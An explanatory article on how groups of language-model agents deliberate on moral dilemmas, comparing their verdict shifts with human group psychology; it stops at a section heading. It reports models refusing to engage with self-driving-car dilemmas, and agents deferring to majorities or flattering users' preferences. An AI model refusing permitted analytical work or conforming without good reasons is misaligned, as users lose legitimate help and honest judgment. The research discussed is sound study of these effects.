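# Multi-agent language-model deliberation on moral dilemmas

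## What it means for language models to deliberate on a moral dilemma

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. In multi-agent deliberation, several instances of such models discuss a question in writing and then give an answer. Computer scientists first tried the method on arithmetic and factual questions, whose answers they could check. Researchers now also use it on moral dilemmas, in which every available choice means giving up something morally important.

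Suppose a hospital in an epidemic has one ventilator left and two patients who will die without it. The doctors give both the same chance of survival. One is an intensive-care nurse who could later return to treating patients, and the other is a retired bus driver. The hospital can give the ventilator to the nurse or draw lots. This is an invented, much simplified version of a case that Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, put to a panel of six agents. There, an English health region had 32 ventilators for 58 patients, and one of the available rules settled a tie for the last ventilator by a lottery weighted toward health workers and people from deprived areas.

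### The anatomy of a discussion

When three agents discuss the ventilator case, each agent is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides such a system into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that writes the model's prompts and processes its answers. In a moral discussion, the harness sends the case to each agent, collects the replies and pastes them into the next prompt. The agents share only this text. When one agent "considers" another's argument, a model is generating a reply to a prompt that contains the argument.

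All three agents may be copies of one model. Copies can still disagree, because a model picks its words partly at random. Researchers can also make agents differ on purpose, by using different models or by assigning each agent a persona, which is a character, social position or ethical outlook to adopt.

In each round, every agent speaks once. In round 1, each agent gives a verdict, which can be a label, a choice or a rating, without seeing the others' answers. Suppose the agents must decide who gets a ventilator during an epidemic, and one of the patients is a nurse. Agent 1 chooses the nurse because she may save further lives. Agent 2 chooses to draw lots because the hospital owes equal care to patients with equal medical need. Agent 3 also chooses to draw lots, but because someone who has spent weeks on a ventilator is unlikely to return to work before the epidemic has passed, so it is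 doubtful that the nurse would save more lives.

Agent 1 has given a utilitarian verdict, one that accepts harm or a broken rule because the total outcome is better. Agent 2 has given a deontological verdict, one that holds to a duty or prohibition even when breaking it would give a better outcome. Agent 3 reaches the same verdict as Agent 2 but bases it on consequences, so an experimenter who counts verdicts would put both in the same category. Most measurements in this field are of verdicts, and a count of verdicts cannot by itself show which kind of reasoning produced them.

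The harness then shows each agent the others' reasons, and in round 2 Agent 1 switches to drawing lots. It writes that Agent 3's point about recovery time has undermined its case. That point may have persuaded Agent 1, or Agent 1 may have switched because two agents disagreed with it and then produced a suitable reason. Researchers call this second possibility conformity, which means moving to a verdict because others hold it, whatever their arguments. The opposite tendency, repeating one's own earlier verdict, is called inertia. A single transcript seldom shows whether argument or conformity moved an agent, and much of the experimental work tries to separate the two.

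The order in which agents answer also matters. In the discussion above, which used the synchronous protocol, all agents answered at the same time and saw each other's answers only in the next round. Under the round-robin protocol, agents answer in turn, and each sees the answers already given in that round. Agent 3 would then have read two verdicts before writing its first, and only Agent 1 would have given its first verdict without seeing another agent's. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran the same dilemmas under both protocols to isolate the effect of this choice.

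A deliberation also needs a rule for when to stop. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared voting rules with consensus rules. Consensus rules require the agents to converge on one answer, with agreement from more than 50 per cent of them for a majority, more than 66 per cent for a supermajority, and all of them for unanimity. Two agents out of three make up 66.7 per cent, which meets both of the lower thresholds. If the rule took effect after round 1, the 2–1 split over the ventilator would end the discussion under either of them, before Agent 1 could change its verdict. Only a unanimity rule would send the group into round 2.

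Under a voting rule, agents can still disagree at the end of the discussion, and their votes decide the group's answer. They may cast one vote each, rank the options, approve several, or divide up to 25 points among them. The choice of rule can reverse the result. Suppose Agent 1 gives all 25 points to the nurse, while the other two agents, who are nearly undecided, each give 13 to the lottery and 12 to the nurse. The nurse wins by 49 points to 26, although two of the three agents prefer the lottery, which would win if each agent cast one vote.

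Designers usually limit the number of rounds in case a group never agrees. Sachdeva and van Nuenen stop after four rounds and record that the group reached no consensus.

Some evidence on whether consensus or voting works better comes from law. *L-MAD* (2026), an evaluation of multi-agent debate on legal reasoning, found that consensus generally beat voting when the underlying models had at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but voting was clearly better with models of about 8 billion. Agents built on the smaller models often adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning without criticism, even when it was badly flawed. This is premature consensus, agreement reached before the group has considered the relevant reasons or minority views. The researchers could identify it because they had a way to tell that the reasoning was flawed.

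Studies also instruct their agents differently. Sachdeva and van Nuenen told their agents that the "number one priority is to determine the correct verdict", and that they should not switch to an incorrect one for the sake of agreement. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, told theirs that the goal was a group consensus, and that they should adjust their opinion if the arguments warranted it. After the discussion, they asked each agent for a private verdict that the others would not see. This is a sensible check on whether agents agreed only for show, but a partial one, because the whole discussion is still in the agent's prompt when it writes its private answer.

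### Three kinds of case

Experimenters use three kinds of material, the oldest of which is the sacrificial dilemma. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can save them by flipping a switch that sends it toward one person instead. In another version, the bystander has to push someone to their death to stop the trolley. Keshmirian and colleagues had agents rate such actions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with higher ratings meaning more utilitarian verdicts. They separated "personal" cases such as the push from "impersonal" ones such as the switch, and they included cases where the harm comes from doing nothing. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes the dilemmas in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, as extensions of the trolley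 problem in which the car can stay on course and hit pedestrians or swerve and sacrifice its passengers.

Sacrificial dilemmas are convenient to study because they set one duty against a number of lives, and psychologists have human answers to compare with. But they are also famous, so a model's training text very probably included many of them, along with commentary. Commercial models may also refuse to answer. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents* reports that in early tests models frequently refused to engage with the car dilemmas, and attributes this to built-in safety mechanisms.

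Sachdeva and van Nuenen used messier, everyday disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge who was at fault. They collected 3,272 posts from the first three months of 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not trained on them, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. The agents chose among the community's five labels: the writer is to blame, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. Because these labels assign blame and none is specifically utilitarian or deontological, the experiment can show which agents adopt other agents' verdicts but cannot easily show a shift toward utilitarian ones.

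Policy and medical cases ask for a rule. Zohny's panel had four to choose from:

- rank patients by their chance of survival, reassess every 48 hours, and allow doctors to withdraw a ventilator and reallocate it;
- rank by prognosis and settle a tie for the last machine by the weighted lottery;
- allocate once and forbid withdrawal unless treatment has become futile;
- give essential workers extra points, with reassessment and withdrawal allowed.

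Utilitarian and deontological thinking lead to different answers about whether a doctor may take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with better prospects, much as they do about the push in the trolley problem. But the panel also had to think about law, public trust and the strain on nurses, which trolley cases leave out.

The three studies also differ in who the agents are and how the talk runs.

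| Study | Agents | Course of the discussion | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keshmirian and colleagues | Two or three copies of one model | Six rounds, working toward a shared rating | Each agent gives a private final rating |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Two or three different models | Up to four rounds, synchronous or round-robin | All agents give the same label, or the limit is reached |
| Zohny | Six personas, all on one model | Opening statements, then rebuttals | Secret ballot on four rules |

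The material, agents and protocol all differ between the studies in this table, so a result from one row is weak evidence about another.

### Where the method came from

The usual starting point is Du, Li and colleagues (2023), *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They had several instances of a model answer a question independently, then gave each one the others' answers and asked it to revise its own. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 67.0 per cent for a single agent to 81.8 per cent, and on school mathematics problems from 77 to 85 per cent. The word "debate" is a little misleading, since the agents did not have to defend opposite sides. Safety researchers had already proposed adversarial debates, with a judge, as a way for people to supervise AI systems. Du and colleagues also found that their agents tended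 to agree with one another and sometimes converged on a wrong answer.

Researchers still dispute how much of the gain comes from the discussion. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues that found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answering when both used the same method of combining answers. If so, most of the apparent gain from discussion may come from collecting several answers and combining them well. In the paper's own experiment, three agents from different vendors privately answered 1,754 questions with known answers, revised their responses over two rounds and then voted. They ended in a 2–1 split on 686 questions, and the outvoted agent was right on 175 of those, about one in four. Majority voting scored 74.3 per cent overall. Choosing the minority answer in exactly those 175 cases would have raised the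 score to 84.3 per cent.

### Verdicts without an answer key

All of these figures depend on a ground truth, an independently known correct answer to check a verdict against. Nobody has such an answer for who should get the last ventilator, so when the agents split 2–1 between the nurse and the lottery, there is no way to score the minority as right.

The standard argument for trusting majorities is also weaker here. The Condorcet jury theorem holds that a majority is more reliable than a single voter when each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. He and colleagues point out that language models tend to violate the second condition, because they learn from similar text and so make similar mistakes. In ethics, both conditions are hard to test, since an experimenter would first have to know which verdicts are errors. Many philosophers think moral questions have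 correct answers, but even if there is a fact about what the hospital ought to do, the experimenter has no way to look it up.

People want group verdicts on moral dilemmas for several reasons. Sachdeva and van Nuenen list arbitration, dispute resolution and mental health support among the settings where developers are already exploring multi-agent systems. Zohny starts from hospital ethics committees, which suffer from delays, limited resources and incomplete records. A committee also normally considers a case with only one set of members, so nobody learns what a different set would have recommended, whereas software can run the same case again with some panellists replaced. Developers of language models are also considering using verdicts reached through group discussion as a training signal, which determines which outputs training makes more likely. Mistakes would spread furthest in this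 use, because the trained model would learn any bias in the group's discussions.

Researchers have found several substitutes for accuracy, none fully satisfying. They can compare the group with human judges, but the Reddit posts were selected because the humans disagreed. *MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning and leaves the verdict open. It checks whether a response weighs the relevant considerations and justifies how they interact, and in some cases accepts an answer that lays out the trade-offs between several valid options. That seems a fair standard for an adviser, but it is less useful for groups, because an agent that merely went along with the majority can still write a well-organised justification. Zohny abandons accuracy and simple consensus as goals, and instead assesses how diverse the justifications were, whether a reader can trace how the panel reached its decision, and whether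 the outcome changes with who sits on the panel. These measures suit a tool for exploring disagreement, but a hospital deciding which patient should get the ventilator would need something more.

One can also measure how far an agent's verdicts move between judging alone and judging in a group. Keshmirian and colleagues did this and found that groups of agents rated harmful sacrifices as more acceptable than single agents did, a shift they call the utilitarian boost. In one of their sample transcripts, two agents discuss a wartime dilemma in which an enemy doctor orders a parent to hand over one of two children for fatal experiments and will take both if the parent refuses. The first agent rates the acceptability of choosing a child at 2, and the second rates it at 3. The first then moves to 4, the second to 5, and the first joins it at 5. Each score was higher than all earlier ones until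 the two agreed, and they finished above 2.5, the average of their opening scores.

This exchange may have brought out a consideration that the first agent had underrated, since the agents dwelt on coercion, and a decision made under such a threat plausibly does deserve a gentler judgment than the opening 2. Or each agent may have endorsed and slightly exaggerated what the last one had written, in which case the score would have climbed whether or not the reasons were any good. The scores would be the same either way, so comparing verdicts from before and after the discussion can show that they changed, but not that they improved. Showing improvement requires a reason to prefer the later verdict other than the agents' agreement on it.

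## What experiments with human groups found

Psychologists compared people's verdicts before and after a discussion long before anyone tried this on language models. Keshmirian and colleagues modelled their test of agents on a study of people, *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022), which reported that small groups judged rule-breaking for the greater good more leniently than their members did alone. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes the two experiments behind this claim in detail.

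### A small shift toward the greater good

For the face-to-face experiment, 73 Germans came to a laboratory in Munich in 16 groups of four or five. Each person privately read 16 short stories and rated how acceptable the main character's choice was on a seven-point scale like the one the agents used, with 4 as morally neutral. In every story, the character had broken a norm and more people had benefited. Half the stories were sacrificial dilemmas from earlier research. Keshmirian and her co-authors wrote the other half, which were closer to ordinary life. In one, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany and keeps quiet, which saves a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. The utilitarian choice here is to do nothing, whereas in the standard dilemmas it nearly always means acting, so a person who merely prefers action can appear utilitarian.

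Each group then discussed eight of the stories for up to three minutes each and had to agree on one rating per story. Afterward, everyone privately rated all 16 again. The eight stories a group had not discussed gave a baseline for how much ratings change when people simply read a story twice.

Before discussion, the stories that groups went on to discuss had an average private rating of 3.99 on a seven-point scale, just below neutral. The average group rating was 4.25, just above neutral. When people rated the stories alone again, their ratings returned to roughly where they had started, and having discussed a story made no difference.

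Groups also stayed within the range of their members' opinions. Each group's most utilitarian member gave an average rating of 4.76, well above the groups' average of 4.25. Curseu, Fodor and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, had 221 people judge ten dilemmas alone and then in small groups. They also found that groups were more utilitarian than their average member but less so than their most utilitarian one. The two agents in the wartime dilemma ended with ratings higher than either had given at the start. One transcript is weak evidence, but human groups did not, on average, go beyond their most utilitarian member.

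Keshmirian considered three ways discussion could change a group's judgments. People might want to look principled, because earlier research had found that observers tend to trust those who refuse to break moral rules, and this would make groups more deontological. People might reason better together, which would raise the group rating and keep later private ratings high. Or being with others might ease the discomfort of approving a broken rule, which would raise ratings only while the group was together. The face-to-face results fit the discomfort explanation best, though it was not among the study's preregistered hypotheses.

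To test it directly, she ran an online experiment with 70 people in 15 groups on Zoom. They judged eight of the original stories and filled in a ten-question anxiety scale after each stage. The average rating rose from 3.87 in private to 4.11 in the group, then fell to 4.01 in private. The rise was statistically reliable, but the later drop was not, and neither was the difference between the two private ratings. Keshmirian counts this as a replication of the temporary boost, but the later private rating kept more than half of the gain (0.14 of 0.24 points), and she reports a statistical power of only 62 per cent for the comparison between group and later private ratings. The evidence that people privately returned to their old opinions is therefore good in the face-to-face experiment and weak online. She had also chosen the eight stories by the size of their original effect, so the replication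 is weak evidence of how far the boost extends to other cases.

Anxiety scores fell after the discussion, as the stress explanation requires. They fell further in the last private stage, so on that explanation people should have been most utilitarian then, but their ratings did not rise. Keshmirian acknowledges this puzzle. Every group went through the stages in the same order, so people may also have relaxed because they had got used to the questions.

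### What moves when a group becomes more utilitarian

A group might rate the journalist's silence higher because it cares more about the 10,000 jobs, cares less about a journalist's duty to report, or judges inaction leniently whatever is at stake. Keshmirian's stories cannot separate these explanations, because the greater good and the norm conflict in every story.

Gawronski and colleagues developed the CNI model in 2017 to pull such causes apart. It treats a verdict as the end of a chain of chances. With probability C, the person's answer follows the consequences. If it does not, then with probability N it follows the moral norm. If neither decides the matter, the person falls back on a general preference and refrains from acting with probability I. For an act that breaks a prohibition but brings the greater good, the chance that someone endorses acting is

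P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

If C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5, then P(act) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.475. If discussion raises C to 0.4, P(act) becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. If it lowers N to 0.3 instead, P(act) becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.545. A group that has become more concerned with outcomes (higher C) and one that has become more careless about killing (lower N) would therefore give almost the same verdicts on the trolley problem.

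The way out is to ask about other cases as well. Researchers write each dilemma in four versions, in which the norm either prohibits the act or requires it (as a doctor's duty requires treating a patient), and the act does either more good than harm or more harm than good. The formula changes to match. When acting does more harm than good, the leading C drops out, because a person who follows consequences will then refrain. When the norm requires the act, the model adds (1 − C)N, because a person who follows the norm will then act. With the same numbers as before, the model gives these chances of endorsing the act:

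| Version of the dilemma | Starting values | C raised to 0.4 | N lowered to 0.3 | I lowered to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm prohibits, more good than harm | 0.475 | 0.55 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Norm prohibits, more harm than good | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Norm requires, more good than harm | 0.825 | 0.85 | 0.755 | 0.895 |
| Norm requires, more harm than good | 0.525 | 0.45 | 0.455 | 0.595 |

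Classic sacrificial dilemmas cover only the top row, where all three changes make a group more willing to act. In the next row, a group that cares more about consequences becomes less willing to act, while a group with weaker norms becomes more willing. Weaker norms and a weaker preference for inaction have different effects only in the cases where the norm requires the act.

Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used this kind of modelling and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but did not differ in sensitivity to norms or in general reluctance to act. If that is right, human groups break a prohibition more readily than individuals when doing so helps more people and less readily when it does not, rather than becoming laxer about rules in general. Language-model agents also show a utilitarian boost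 in groups, but in several models it seems to arise in other ways.

More thinking does not obviously explain the human result either. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to norms but no more sensitive to consequences. The comparison is loose because it runs across separate experiments, but it suggests that talking with others has an effect that reflecting alone does not.

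Baron and Goodwin criticized the CNI model in 2020, arguing that participants often interpret the added cases differently from the experimenters. Some endorse options that the researchers classified as going against both the norm and the consequences, presumably because these participants have some further consequence in mind. The accuracy of an estimate of C therefore depends on that classification.

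*Compromising on Moral Issues*, a conference talk by Germar on two preregistered studies, presents a different challenge. Participants judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again. For each dilemma, they rated how acceptable the utilitarian and deontological options were and how far morality required each. Germar found evidence against a utilitarian shift. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required, which he describes as settling on the least common denominator.

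Suppose one member of a hospital committee thinks that fairness requires a lottery for the last ventilator, and another thinks that the hospital must give it to the nurse. Neither will accept that the other's choice is required, but both may agree that either choice is acceptable. A researcher who asked only how acceptable it is to favour the nurse would record a utilitarian boost. Keshmirian's participants rated only the utilitarian decision, so her results could partly reflect this effect.

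The CNI results count against a general rise in permissiveness as a full explanation. The usual CNI question is whether the act is acceptable, so a group that had grown more permissive in general should accept the act more often in all four versions of a dilemma. That would appear as a lower I, the model's measure of general preference for inaction, but Rokosz and colleagues found no such difference. The human boost is probably real but small, and its apparent size depends on what the experimenter asks.

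People can also attend to outcomes without adding them up. Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021) studied how people divide resources and found that discussion turned attention to the worst off. For example, money could be divided among three people as 100 each; 120, 150 and 200; or 50, 200 and 400. Someone who wants equality picks the first division, someone who wants the largest total picks the last, and someone who focuses on the poorest person picks the middle one, which is unequal but leaves nobody below 120. The same concern for the poorest could lead one group to move from equal shares to the middle division, which raises the total and looks utilitarian, and another to move there from the last division, which lowers the total by 180 and looks like the opposite. Keshmirian cites this study as evidence that moral change through deliberation tends to last, and argues that the temporary boost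 in her own experiments therefore had some other source.

### How groups reach agreement without good reasons

People may go along with a group verdict that they do not privately hold. The best-known evidence for this comes from a visual task rather than a moral one. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated a student among confederates posing as participants, and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On 12 of 18 trials the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them on about a third of those trials, although people who did the task alone almost never made a mistake. When one confederate gave the right answer, the students made about a quarter as many errors as they did when the confederates all agreed on the wrong one.

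Asch's students could check the majority's answer by looking at the lines, but a moral dilemma offers no such check, so it may be reasonable to treat other people's verdicts as evidence. Psychologists distinguish normative conformity, in which people go along in public but keep their own view, from informational conformity, in which other people's judgments change their minds. Keshmirian reviews four experiments on conformity in moral judgment, and their results conflict. Kundu and Cummins used a procedure like Asch's and found that the majority could push people toward approving or condemning an act. Bostyn and Roets told people what percentage of others had favoured each option and found that only deontological majorities had any influence. Rom and Conway found that people adjusted their public answers to suit an observer but kept their private ones, while Cornwell and colleagues found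 that private attitudes changed as well.

If the asymmetry that Bostyn and Roets reported holds generally, plain conformity should push groups toward deontological verdicts, so it could not produce the utilitarian boost on its own. In Keshmirian's data, the group's rating did follow its members' opening opinions, and groups with a utilitarian majority agreed on higher ratings than groups with a deontological one. Curseu and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of majority influence. Their groups became more utilitarian where members disagreed about the issue, and less so where members departed from the group's norms.

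Discussion can also make a group more extreme. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how members tend to come out of deliberation holding a stronger version of the view they already leaned toward. He gives two main reasons. A group that leans one way will mostly produce arguments for that side, so each member hears new reasons for what they already believe. People also care how they compare with others, so someone who considered himself firmly committed may take a more extreme position when he finds that everyone else is firmly committed too.

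Sunstein later tested this on moral and political questions with David Schkade and Reid Hastie. They put about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, into groups with others from their own city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also grew more alike, even in the anonymous statements people wrote afterwards.

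Keshmirian took her procedure from Myers and Kaplan (1976), a polarization study in which people discussed simulated court cases. Discussion made them harsher on defendants who already looked guilty and more lenient on the others. A group that starts out disapproving of a broken rule should disapprove more strongly if discussion polarizes it, and less strongly if there is a utilitarian boost, a general pull in groups toward the greater good. Germar found that collective judgments moved toward the group's majority opinion and changed what members thought in private afterwards. If the direction of the shift depends on the group's members, large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over many groups, and a sample with mostly utilitarian members would produce a boost even if groups had no general tendency toward one.

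A group may also fail to use what its members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. One candidate was the best on the full set of facts, and 83 per cent of groups chose him when every member had read everything. In other groups, each member received only some of the facts in his favour, too few to show that he was the best, though together the members had all the information they needed. Fewer than a quarter of those groups chose him. Researchers call such a set-up a hidden profile.

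The same thing could happen when a committee decides who gets the ventilator. Suppose all three members know that the nurse could save further lives. One member also knows that her recovery would take months, another that she has already resigned, and the third that the hospital has publicly promised equal priority. Each might think that a single doubt does not outweigh the main argument. If the discussion stays on the fact they all share, the committee will vote for the nurse, and with great confidence, because three people reached the same view independently.

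### When deliberation goes well

Some groups resolve real disagreement. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2019) ran experiments with live audiences in two countries, with 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another. Participants judged how acceptable a controversial act was and how confident they felt, then formed groups of three and tried to agree. The groups that reached agreement often included people who were unsure of their extreme views and someone who was confident in a moderate one. The researchers called these confident moderates "confident grays". They had the greatest weight in the final judgment, and the researchers suggest that they acted as mediators.

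The outcome measured was agreement rather than correctness, and a confident moderate can be wrong when one of the extremes is right. The researchers also did not assign people to be confident or moderate, so people who hold moderate views firmly may have helped groups agree because they were also good at listening. Still, the result suggests a reason why groups of the same size and with the same spread of opinion can reach such different outcomes.

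Hospitals have developed a slower method called moral case deliberation, in which a group of doctors, nurses and others meets with a trained facilitator to discuss a real case from their own ward, often for about an hour. In one common version, the person who brought the case describes what happened and names the dilemma. The others ask questions until they can imagine being in that position. The group lists the people involved and what each of them values, and looks for alternatives to the obvious options. Each participant then writes down what they would do and why, and the group examines the differences.

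*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) cites research on this practice as evidence that structured discussion brings up considerations people had missed and works detailed facts into their judgment. That would help with the failure Stasser and Titus observed. This evidence is weaker than the laboratory results because most evaluations rely on participants' reports of their own experience, and a ward has no comparison group that decided the same case without talking. But Keshmirian's groups had only three minutes per story, which she lists as a weakness of her design. Her finding that private opinions barely moved may apply more to short conversations among strangers than to deliberation in general.

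### Rules for groups of agents, and where they may not carry over

This research suggests four rules for anyone setting up a group of agents.

- Collect a private verdict with reasons from every agent before any of them sees another's answer. Asch's students went wrong after hearing the others, and without the opening ratings nobody could have measured the boost at all.
- Mix the membership. Like-minded groups hear arguments for one side and drift further toward it.
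- Protect dissent. One ally was enough to free most of Asch's students from the majority, so a group should keep a minority view alive until someone has answered it.
- Have agents lay out the facts that only they hold before they discuss verdicts, because groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows.

Each rule is harder to apply when the group members are programs. For example, private first verdicts are easy to collect under the synchronous protocol, but they are valuable in human groups because people have different experiences and make different mistakes. Getting the same verdict from three copies of one model is closer to asking one person three times than to asking three people. Personas may widen the range of arguments, but they probably all share the underlying model's blind spots.

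Copies of a model that receive the same case description also have no unshared facts. A designer can create a hidden profile by giving each agent a different part of the file. This makes sense if the agents really have different sources, such as a patient's records and the hospital's legal advice. Otherwise it only adds a problem for the agents to solve.

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that group members thought of more new ideas when someone sincerely disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. A language-model agent instructed to object is also playing a role, and the other agents may treat its objections as part of that role. The nearest thing to a sincere dissenter is perhaps a different model that reaches the minority verdict without being told to.

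The explanations transfer to agents even less well than the rules do. People conform partly because they have to live with the others afterwards, but an agent has no reputation to protect once the program ends. The stress explanation also has no obvious counterpart in a language model. Agents may still defer to others without having any of the human motives, because models learn from text written by people who felt social pressure, and companies then train them to give answers that users like. So if agents shift toward the greater good in a group, or give way to a majority, the cause may not be the same as in human groups, even though the behavior is similar.

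Experimenters can make agents forget a discussion and judge the story afresh, or replay the same conversation with one member replaced, by changing only the prompt. Keshmirian could not do either with her human participants.

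## Copies of one model in discussion: the shift toward utilitarian verdicts

Human groups in Keshmirian's research judged broken rules a little more leniently while they were together. Keshmirian and colleagues compared single language-model agents with small groups of agents to see whether they shift in the same way. In the main experiment, each group consisted of copies of one model.

The researchers tested six models. Five are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. The sixth was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A solo agent wrote one argument and one rating. Agents in a group spoke in turn, ended every message with a score, and gave private ratings after the sixth round.

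Keshmirian and colleagues interpreted the human participants' return to their earlier private ratings as a sign of normative conformity. The agents' shift persisted in their private ratings, but their prompts still contained the discussion and a reminder that the goal had been consensus. The human participants had only their memory of a three-minute talk.

Each discussion also ran for six rounds even if the agents agreed earlier, and in the transcript of the wartime dilemma about the two children, part of the rise in ratings came after they had agreed. Both agents had reached 5 by the third round. In the fourth, the second agent moved to 6 because their scores "might still underestimate the complexity of the situation", and the first agent followed. Their private ratings were 7 and 6. The only new consideration after they agreed was that the parent might grow as a person through the ordeal,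 which is a poor reason to find the choice more acceptable.

### How large the shift is

Ratings from 1 to 7 are ordered, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. The researchers therefore used an ordinal regression, which assumes that acceptability lies on a continuous line divided by six cut points into the seven ratings. It estimates how far being in a group moves an agent's ratings along that line. The regression is "mixed-effects" because it also gives each dilemma its own starting point and its own drift over repeated presentations. The starting points differ because some acts look worse than others to any judge.

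Across all the sacrificial dilemmas, the estimated effect of being in a group was 0.31 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.046. Being in a group therefore multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.36 (e^0.31). For example, if a solo agent has a 25 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 3) of rating an act at 4 (neutral) or higher, an agent that has been through a group discussion would have a 31 per cent chance.

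That average covers both personal and impersonal dilemmas. For personal dilemmas, the estimate was 0.594, which would raise the 25 per cent to 38 per cent. Impersonal dilemmas showed no significant change.

The models also differed a good deal. The last column of the table below applies each model's estimate to the same invented starting point of 25 per cent.

| Model | Estimate | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a rating of 4 or higher, if 25 per cent alone |
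|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 63 per cent |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 53 per cent |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 43 per cent |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 40 per cent |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 40 per cent |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 37 per cent |

GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in triads. Keshmirian and colleagues add on their NeurIPS poster that it also appeared in groups of four.

These are sizeable effects, but swapping GPT-4.1 for QwQ changes the verdicts more than putting either model in a group. Alone, QwQ rated personal dilemmas 3.56 on average and GPT-4.1 rated them 2.66. On the regression's scale that gap is 2.13, larger than any group effect in the table.

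Adding a third agent did not strengthen the shift. The estimates for personal dilemmas were 0.712 for pairs and 0.572 for triads, which did not differ significantly. The poster's figures are slightly different (0.736 and 0.554) but support the same conclusion. If agents moved because they were outnumbered, triads should probably have moved further, since a pair has no majority.

The standard errors are probably too small, because agents that have just taken part in the same conversation do not give independent ratings and the regression has no term for the conversation. In the worst case, the three members of a triad always finish on the same number and count as one observation, so the standard errors should be about 1.7 times as large (the square root of three). The z-value for personal dilemmas, the estimate divided by its standard error, would then fall from 11.7 to about 6.8, still far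 above the usual threshold of 1.96. GPT-4.1's would fall from 3.35 to 1.93, just below the threshold. The regression also assumes that discussion has the same effect on every dilemma, so it cannot show whether a few dilemmas account for most of the shift.

### Where the shift does not appear

The researchers illustrate personal and impersonal dilemmas with two versions of nearly the same case. A doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease, and there is no legal way to stop him. The doctor considers poisoning the patient in the personal version, and pressing a hospital override that will automatically end his life in the impersonal one. The patient dies and the others are saved in both versions, but discussion raised the ratings only for personal dilemmas. The poster's estimate for impersonal dilemmas is −0.023, which is practically zero.

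This null result rules out the simplest sceptical explanation, that talking or being told to agree makes agents rate everything higher. But drift toward the scale's neutral midpoint of 4 could explain both results. The six models' solo averages on personal dilemmas ran from 2.66 to 3.56, all on the disapproving side, so a group that drifted toward 4 would look more utilitarian. Impersonal cases usually seem less bad, so their ratings may start closer to 4 and have less room to drift. Acts that solo agents rate above 4 would provide a test. A utilitarian shift should raise those ratings, and drift toward the midpoint should lower them.

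The wartime transcript suggests that drift doesn't fully explain the shift, since the agents went well past 4. So do the results from 32 dilemmas based on real historical events, where groups gave more utilitarian verdicts than solo agents on both killing and lesser harms, with a large estimate of 2.12. These results are also hard to reconcile with the poster's conclusion that the shift is confined to direct harm, because some of the dilemmas involved non-lethal harm or resource trade-offs.

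A separate comparison of actions and omissions gave mixed results. The character breaks a norm by doing something, such as flipping a switch, in the action dilemmas and by failing to act in the omission dilemmas. In the action dilemmas, Qwen3 and QwQ shifted strongly toward utilitarian action, Qwen2.5 shifted strongly away from it (−1.23), and the other three models barely moved. Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 became less accepting of omissions (−1.05 and −1.92), while Qwen2.5 became more accepting.

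The action column gives identical entries for Qwen3 and QwQ (an estimate of 1.59, a standard error of 0.22 and a z-value of 7.14). Two models are very unlikely to match that closely by chance, so one entry is probably a copy of the other. At most two of the six models showed a boost for actions, and perhaps only one did. All six shifted on personal dilemmas, but the direction of the shift on other dilemmas depends on the model and on how the dilemma is constructed.

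The published comparison also lacks a non-moral baseline, because it compares personal cases with impersonal ones and both are moral. If two agents rated how acceptable it was to take the bus instead of the train, and their ratings also rose over six rounds, the rise would mostly reflect how agents discuss rating scales, not ethics.

### Impartiality or tolerance of harm

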